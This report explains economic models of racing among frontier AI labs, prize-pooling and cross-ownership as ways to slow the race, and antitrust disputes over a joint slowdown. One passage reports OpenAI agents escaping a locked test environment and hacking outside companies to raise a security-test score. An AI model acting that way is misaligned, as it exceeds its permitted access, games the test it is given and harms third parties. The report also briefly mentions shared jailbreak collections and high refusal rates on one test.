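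For a leader with a comfortable lead, the pledge would only cost money. In the two-firm example, the leader is ahead by more than 0.5 in about 56 per cent of races, and it would then choose full safety even without the pledge. As in an ordinary patent race with a favourite, the firms therefore need a binding contract before they know who is ahead.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives anything up by signing first. Enforcement is harder, and they note O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a company rich enough to owe the donation might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

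### How much delay a racing lab will accept

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how careful to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), instead models AI labs that put a fixed effort into safety and choose how fast to go. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable and another 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

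Delay affects the danger in two ways. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level with systems that are already dangerous. Gan chose numbers that make the first effect larger at the speeds that matter.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a secure value, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Gan measures danger as a monthly rate that adds up over time. A rate of 1 per cent a month accumulates to 12 per cent over a year, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which accumulated danger falls if every lab takes one month longer.

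With *N* labs, a lab that considers taking another month weighs three things.

- It receives everything a month later, which costs it the monthly interest rate *r*.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize. This costs κ(*N* − 1)*q*/*N* of its stake, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds and *q* is the share of the labs' total value that goes to the winner as the prize.
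- It makes only its own work safer, so it removes just *V*/*N* of the danger.

The lab accepts the delay if the third amount is at least as large as the first two together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*q*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. In the main calibration there are three labs, the interest rate is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075, and the prize is three times one lab's secure value, so *q* is one half. A month's head start then raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to about 35 per cent, which adds 2.5 per cent to the value of its stake. The hurdle's first term is 0.75 per cent and its second is 7.5 per cent, which total about 8.3 per cent. A racing lab will refuse a month's delay that removes less danger than that.

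Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so none loses ground and the delay removes the full *V*. The labs therefore accept another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent. When they race, the threshold is 33 times as high. Gan's common rule is the best plan for the labs as a group among those that set the same pace for every lab. It does not account for the interests of customers, who might want the technology sooner, or of everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

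### What pooling the prize would do

Gan doesn't model prize-sharing, but the hurdle formula shows what it would do. If each of the three labs has a secure value of 1, the prize is 3 and the labs' total value is 6. If they agree in advance to divide half the prize equally, each lab has 1.5 for certain and only 1.5 is left to win. The total is still 6, so the contested share falls from a half to a quarter. Gan reports the outcome for a contested share of 0.25 as a test of the model, and the hurdle in that case is the same as under this agreement. If the labs pool the whole prize, arriving first wins nothing extra, which is Gan's case without a contest.

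| Arrangement among three labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the whole prize | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half the prize pooled equally | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Whole prize pooled equally | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

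The two middle rows are an inference from Gan's results. They assume that each lab collects its share of the pool when it completes its own takeoff. If a lab could collect its share as soon as the winner finished, it would have less reason to hurry, and the labs would probably go more slowly than the table shows.

If the three labs pool half the prize, the winner gets two-thirds of the whole prize and each loser gets a sixth. This prevents more than a third of the risk. Pooling the whole prize prevents most of the risk, but the labs still go faster than under the common rule because each considers only a third of the danger that a joint slowdown would remove.

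Unlike the firms that split the prize equally in the earlier worked example, Gan's labs have no reason to free-ride, because their payoffs include no research costs. Real labs spend heavily on research, so complete pooling might slow them by more than the table indicates. The efficient payment, which compensates a loser for its lost place in the race, would change if it also had to account for the danger.

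Pooling results does even better in this model. Gan considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately, so all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research changes the danger at every lab, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. The labs choose the same pace as under the common rule, and the risk falls to 6 per cent. A joint venture that immediately shared every finding with all the labs should have the same effect. Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could use what they published.

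Other changes help less. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent, slightly worse than pooling half the prize. If only one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is 57 per cent. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

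### How much depends on the assumed danger

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to Gan's model, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent and refits the model, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent, and complete pooling would reduce it to about 10 per cent. Pooling half the prize would lower the hurdle only from about 1.7 to 1.2 per cent a month, because the prize accounts for less of the hurdle than it did when the risk was 75 per cent.

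The importance of the prize also depends on what else has changed. If nothing else has, removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If a law first makes each lab bear the full danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

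A reward for speed weakens safety more when a lab ignores part of the danger it creates. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a safety benefit to offset the same reward. Prize-sharing, which reduces that reward, therefore has most to offer where labs would bear little of the harm they risk causing.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the contest isn't needed to explain the racing, because interest and the neglected danger are enough to make labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, however, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk in the model.

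Nobody has measured κ for AI companies. Gan assumed that racing labs would devote half of their computing power to capability research, then calculated how strongly a head start must affect the prize to make that choice profitable. The finding that the contest drives most of the race at high risk follows largely from this assumption. If racing labs devoted a quarter instead, the race would carry a risk of 66 per cent.

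The case for any slowdown depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, delay in Gan's calibration would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. A very fast takeoff also weakens the case for delay, because it makes each extra month of exposure more dangerous. If the full-speed takeoff took 12 months or less and κ stayed the same, racing labs would put all computing power not reserved for safety into capability research.

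### When firms hold back without a contract

A firm that shares the danger may slow down out of self-interest if it expects its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is known to be safe.

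Suppose racing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, while a rival doing the same lowers them by 10 per cent. Safety knowledge advances at half top speed, and the danger beyond the safe level is constant. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster occurs. If both keep to the safe pace, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without danger.

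If the danger is below 5 per cent a year, both firms are better off racing and have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, however much outsiders stand to lose. Above 5 per cent, both prefer the safe pace, and each can keep to it if it expects its rival to do the same. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead gives up 10 points of growth a year by slowing down, so racing remains self-enforcing until the danger reaches 10 per cent a year. Between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

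Holding back is harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new capabilities earn money, create danger and become visible to its rival only once the firm deploys them. The firm could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. In the example, with a danger of 6 per cent a year and an interest rate of 12 per cent, firms can sustain the safe pace only if progress stays hidden for less than about three years. If every rate were ten times as high, as might happen in a fast-moving industry, the limit would be under four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal work could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

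Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a race is close can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other during the race, so each can hold back while watching for signs that the other has sped up. A prize-sharing contract needs less of this monitoring because it reduces the reward for getting ahead.

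*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model that shows how trust matters. Firms can only keep advancing or stop for good, and the danger comes from advancing further, not from using what they already have. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If firms learn immediately when a rival stops, they all stop by a predictable point. If the news travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster news can also do harm at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

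### Racing at a negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, as the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed, and the existential risk rises. Beyond a critical number, each firm expects to be worse off if any of them succeeds, but they keep racing.

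According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose the winner gains 100 from success, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. A firm that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins three equal rivals and the risk doesn't change, it has a one-in-four chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, so its expected loss falls to 65. It would join even if its entry raised the risk to 46 per cent.

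Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. Below the critical number of firms, more resources can also make it safer, so limits on computing power could make it less safe in a concentrated industry. They also see benefits in commitments to slow down, since rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, a small slowdown by one of three labs has almost no effect on the others, and with a smaller prize the others would speed up.

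In both models, the race becomes riskier as more firms join, but the models hold different things fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and usually assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. When each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

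Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may lead firms to release AI too early, but may also lead them to wait for a rival to release first and reveal the risks. If firms are already waiting for each other, a larger payment to the loser would give them another reason to wait.

### What evidence the models use

These models work out the consequences of assumed dangers and prizes, and none estimates either from the behaviour of AI companies. They share the plausible premise that a firm loses some of its lead by taking more care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The report also finds little evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic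 Risk* (2025) cites AI labs that have closed safety teams as a sign that competitors are cutting safety to gain speed. But a company may close a team for other reasons, such as a reorganisation or an internal dispute.

Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule and Gan's model both assume that safety doesn't help a lab win, which might be wrong for some kinds of safety work. In the scoring rule, each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed and doesn't affect a lab's chance of winning the prize. But if customers prefer reliable systems, a safer product can help a company win, and pooling the prize would weaken its reason to build one.

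The effect of a head start on market share should be easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, a lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finish together. Past releases of AI models could show whether customers stay with the first company to offer a new capability or switch when a rival catches up. If they switch quickly, finishing first is worth less than Gan assumes, and sharing the prize would do less to slow the race.

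## How far frontier AI companies fit the race models

A patent race ends when one firm gets the patent, but the competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has no such clear end, because their customers can switch whenever a rival releases a better model. Several other assumptions of the race models also fit these companies only partly.

### One finish line or a series of releases

The lead changes hands often. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, as saying that one laboratory's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week. The research group Epoch AI expects new frontier abilities to be widely available in less than a year, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives this as a reason to doubt that a company can keep a market advantage without improving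 its models. The prize for a single release is roughly what the company earns from its head start. If the leader makes an extra $10 million a day and rivals catch up in 60 days, the prize is $600 million, and by then work on the next release has already begun.

Companies can still rush when the prizes are small. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that market pressure led OpenAI to release the model sooner instead of scaling it up. But a contract that splits one prize 75–25 doesn't suit a series of releases. The companies would have to share profits continuously, which would weaken their incentive to compete on both price and speed.

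A finish line could still appear if AI takes over most AI research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen their lead even if rivals' computing power keeps pace. Today's releases would then matter mostly for the position they give a company in a later, larger race, as in Gan's model of the takeoff period. Nobody knows yet whether leads will compound this way, but the case for a prize-sharing agreement is much stronger if one company may end up with most of the reward.

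Companies that wanted to share such a prize would need to define winning. OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to define a similar endpoint, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim to have achieved it. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. A profit test is easy to check, but it may be met too late to slow a race. An expert panel can act earlier, though its judgment is open to dispute.

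The companies may not want the same prize. Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese developers aim for cheap models instead of the most capable ones. An agreement to slow frontier development would matter less to such a company, and the members would have less reason to worry if the company stayed out.

### How much research the companies repeat

Most research computing goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research computing spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both much smaller Chinese companies. A venture that pooled only final training runs would therefore have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research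 computing. Most of the possible saving would come from sharing experiments, which each company has good reason to keep secret.

These figures show where duplication could occur, but not how much there is. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models, although that figure is probably too low. Followers may be repeating the leaders' experiments or trying different things. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has found new methods that save computing power and that other laboratories can use.

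Rivals converged quickly on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several laboratories followed within months, according to Epoch AI, sometimes with several times less training compute. They therefore didn't repeat all of OpenAI's spending, though they probably repeated some of it. This convergence also fits Dasgupta and Maskin's argument that rivals choose projects that are too similar.

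### How quickly results spread

Ideas move between laboratories through publications, gossip and staff who change jobs. A company that learns a rival's method still has to test it and train a new model, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI adds that leading laboratories also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

Followers can also learn from a leader's product through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that Chinese organisations have used American models'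 output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

Copying works best when the copy is not much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. In Epoch AI's comparison of models trained on its answers, one of about the same working size scored 72.6 per cent, while the smallest scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI roughly guesses that copying cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which is probably too little to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' supply.

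Under Katz and Ordover's test, this leakage means that a joint budget's effect depends on which companies share it. A joint budget would slow down two leaders that keep their methods secret, because extra research by one mostly hurts the other. It could speed up the work of a leader and a company that copies it, since extra research may help both.

### Is the reward larger than the value?

Users seem to get far more from AI than they pay for it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, based on how much people would want to be paid to give it up for a month. They put the leading providers' revenue at about $7 billion. In the worked example of a patent race, a slowdown could help only if the prize exceeded about half of the invention's value, and these providers collected well under a tenth of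 the estimated value of AI. But the survey measured the value of existing products, not of getting the next one sooner, and companies invest for future profits that may be much larger.

It also left out the dangers. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. OpenAI paused model training afterwards. Governments and criminals have also used AI in cyberattacks, as Chris Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned that the threat is greatest for poorly defended water, energy and health services.

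Suppose that in the worked example the winner gains 100 and users gain another 300. Returning to the joint optimum would then help society only if the expected harm exceeded about 260, leaving the invention worth less than about 140. Below that level of harm, the benefits of speed outweigh the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the catastrophe would have to cost more than about 5,200, or 13 times the total benefit. Someone who fears that advanced AI could kill most people will easily accept that figure, but someone who has in mind a bad year of cyberattacks won't. A smaller danger would be enough if a slower pace also made the technology safer, as in Gan's model.

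This disagreement explains much of the dispute over whether the race is wasteful. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Baasch, by contrast, called the constant overtaking "a blessing". *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes companies competing hard for users, with some cheap models now able to do many of the coding tasks that increased Anthropic's revenue.

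The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of competition. Buyers benefit when several companies sell similar models today, while the petition is about how soon much more powerful models arrive. An agreement could in principle slow the development of more powerful models without affecting competition among current ones. In practice, companies sell each new model as a product, so users would lose something from any delay.

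### The developers outside an agreement

Chinese companies are the most important likely outsiders, and estimates of how far behind they are vary a good deal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on a fixed set of tasks, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at models that anyone can download and run, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score.

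| Chinese model | Time of comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days, rising to 93 by 3 December | Raschka |

The gap looks smaller in the later rows, but the two sources measure it differently. The gap also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in a general ranking of text models. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. American companies may also have better models that they haven't released.

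Even an eight-month lead over China leaves little room for a slowdown that China doesn't join. In Gan's example, three labs that pool half the prize take 29 months instead of 18. A rival that keeps to the old pace would finish first, in month 26 if it starts eight months behind and in month 21 if it starts three months behind.

This comparison is too gloomy for two reasons. First, Chinese companies have much less computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Second, Chinese companies catch up partly by imitating American models, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that better safeguards against copying partly caused a delay to Z.ai's next large model. They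 also say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if new American rules cut off its access to overseas computing power entirely.

An agreement among American companies could therefore gain some time, but probably months rather than years. It would gain less if the outsiders found their own methods or got more chips.

### Promising to help the leader

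In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race models, that corresponds to a success rate of about 35 per cent a year.

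The promise pools research effort, because OpenAI would help the other project, but it guarantees OpenAI no share of the prize. A company that is well behind gives up little by keeping it. In the two-stage race described earlier, a follower still working on research has a position worth only 2.0 once its rival has moved on to development. If the follower quit, the leader's position would rise in value by about 2.4, so the leader could compensate the follower in full. When both firms have reached development, each position is worth 23.2, and quitting would be a real sacrifice. But the Charter's promise would not apply then, because neither firm is clearly first.

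If OpenAI stepped aside, the leader could still become more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader chooses more safety when its nearest rival is further behind. The benefit is largest if only two companies are close. With five frontier laboratories, another rival may be almost as close to the leader as OpenAI was, and a leader that gained OpenAI's staff and computing power might go faster.

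In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the Charter promise and a cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap in effect made the prize smaller, much as a pledge under the Windfall Clause would, but OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares in its 2025 restructuring.

It is now unclear whether the promise still holds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that Altman's *Our principles* (2026) doesn't mention stepping aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In a close race, this collaboration might do more than the old promise because every company would slow down, but Altman specifies no trigger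 and doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action.

### Owning part of a rival

Some AI companies already hold minority stakes in rivals, which reduce how much they lose if those rivals win, as in Kyle and Meng's model. Google, for example, owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring and agreed the following month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

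Suppose firm A in the worked example with a prize of 100 owned 14 per cent of firm B, and A's managers counted that stake as part of A's profit. A would lower its success rate from 0.154 to 0.147, while B would barely change its own. This would recover about a tenth of the value that racing wastes. If each firm owned 14 per cent of the other, both would slow to 0.145 and recover about a quarter of that value. They would reach the joint optimum only if each owned half of the other.

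Owning shares in a rival has a practical advantage over a prize-sharing contract because nobody has to define what counts as winning. The shares rise in value if the rival does well. But the stake pools profits, not research, so the companies may go on repeating each other's experiments. It also outlasts the race, so it can weaken competition for customers.

Investors that hold stakes in several AI companies would prefer those companies to waste less on racing, but this preference has little effect unless the managers take the investors' other holdings into account. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked the investors not to back Anthropic, xAI and some other competitors, according to The Information, although it didn't bind them by contract.

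A commercial deal can also give one company an interest in another's growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX therefore earns money from its rivals' work but also speeds it up. The companies share facilities but not results, so the arrangement does little to stop them duplicating each other's research.

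### A single laboratory

Some proposals would replace the competitors with one project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work elsewhere and share the benefits.

A consortium of this kind would pool budgets, facilities, results and rights to the product. Its researchers would have no rival to beat and no reason to hide a failed experiment, so it could end both racing and duplication. But this depends largely on the ban on rival projects. Without it, the consortium would be one more competitor, and perhaps a very fast one, given its members' combined computing power. Stopping Chinese developers would require China's agreement, so the proposal is far more ambitious than a venture among companies.

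A single laboratory would leave no other team to succeed if it failed, and having other teams may be valuable in the search for ways to make AI safe. The project would also put a great deal of power in a few hands. Altman objects to a small group of companies controlling superintelligence, and his objection also applies to an international project unless its members can hold it to account. The danger of concentrated power is real even though OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding such a project.

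Companies in a smaller joint venture could share early research but build their own products. That is difficult now because the frontier companies already sell the results of their research, and firms in Erkal and Minehart's model usually stop sharing before they reach that stage.

### Sharing only safety work

The companies do share some safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. These refusals made the models less useful on the test but less likely to give a false answer.

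In the exercise, the two companies pooled tests and access to their models without revealing how they trained them. This could discourage cutting corners, because a company has more reason to fix its models' weaknesses if it expects a rival to publish them. But the models tested were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release.

The Frontier Model Forum does this kind of work more regularly. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX is not a member, nor is any Chinese developer. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement that, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers flaws in models, threats from attackers, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's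 safeguards, and improved safety procedures.

Joint budgets suit this research because they increase research when spillovers are large, and a safety discovery that any company can use has large spillovers. The amounts are still small. Meserole says the Forum has allocated a little over $10 million to research and evaluations since 2023, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025 alone. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a much larger international AI Safety Project, which would give outside researchers computing power and access to advanced models, but they warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

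Shared safety research leaves the reward for winning unchanged, so it may achieve little by itself, just as larger safety budgets achieved little in Gan's model. It could do more if a lack of safety knowledge were holding a cautious company back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can safely go faster when that knowledge advances faster.

The Forum's work against copying may even strengthen the reason to race. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to help each other detect attempts to distil their models. They have a safety argument for this, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes. They also have money at stake, since American authorities estimate the lost revenue at billions of dollars a year, according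 to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

If copying would take 20 of the winner's 100 in the worked example, stopping it would raise each firm's success rate from about 0.125 to 0.154. The members would race harder because the winner would keep the full prize. But the outsiders would also fall further behind, which would make it easier for the members to sustain a slowdown if they ever agreed on one.

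## Antitrust and agreements among frontier AI companies

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies spoke publicly about slowing down together, and competition law soon became part of the argument over whether they could. The debate has been almost entirely about pauses and slowdowns rather than profit-pooling, so anyone asking how a court would treat a shared prize still has to reason from the older cases on newspapers and supermarkets.

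### From withdrawn guidelines to a request for exemption

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines for American companies that wanted to work with competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written a paper and two essays on what the lack of guidance means for AI companies. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thought the FTC's new leadership might be willing to write new guidelines.

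The agencies opened a public inquiry into the subject in the first half of 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect joint safety work among AI companies. Around the same time, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as saying the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the government for help and did not promise one another to slow down. The difference matters because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for something that would reduce competition.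 Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on September 4, some politicians called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, without waiting for federal action, and to let third parties verify it. The letter was not a law, so following it would not have protected a company from an antitrust suit.

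In his essay of September 12, Dario Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani reports that Altman replied that they could begin without an exemption or new legislation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies went further and asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

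Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The bill still had to pass Congress.

### The subscribers' suit and the White House accord

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the four as users in Florida and California.

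The plaintiffs say the companies reached their agreement largely in public, when leaders of the other three endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They treat the July statement as an earlier step towards the same agreement.

A claim of this kind depends on proving an agreement. Judges don't infer one merely because rivals in a small industry watch each other and behave alike, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The companies could argue that four executives merely expressed the same opinion on the same day. The plaintiffs could reply that Amodei made an offer and the others accepted it. The outcome may depend largely on whether the companies committed to anything definite and on what they did afterwards.

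The plaintiffs would also have to value models that don't exist yet to show that slower progress has made their subscriptions worth less. Suppose they could show that a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less for a year, and that the class had 10 million members. Their loss would be $120 million, the court would triple it to $360 million, and any one of the four companies could be liable for all of it. But to prove any loss, they would need evidence of how quickly the companies would have improved their products without the agreement.

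The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They reject an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", a phrase Huamani quotes from the complaint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, but he believes that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make this more likely.

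The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it dismisses the case because the companies never made an agreement, the decision will give little guidance on whether a real agreement would be lawful.

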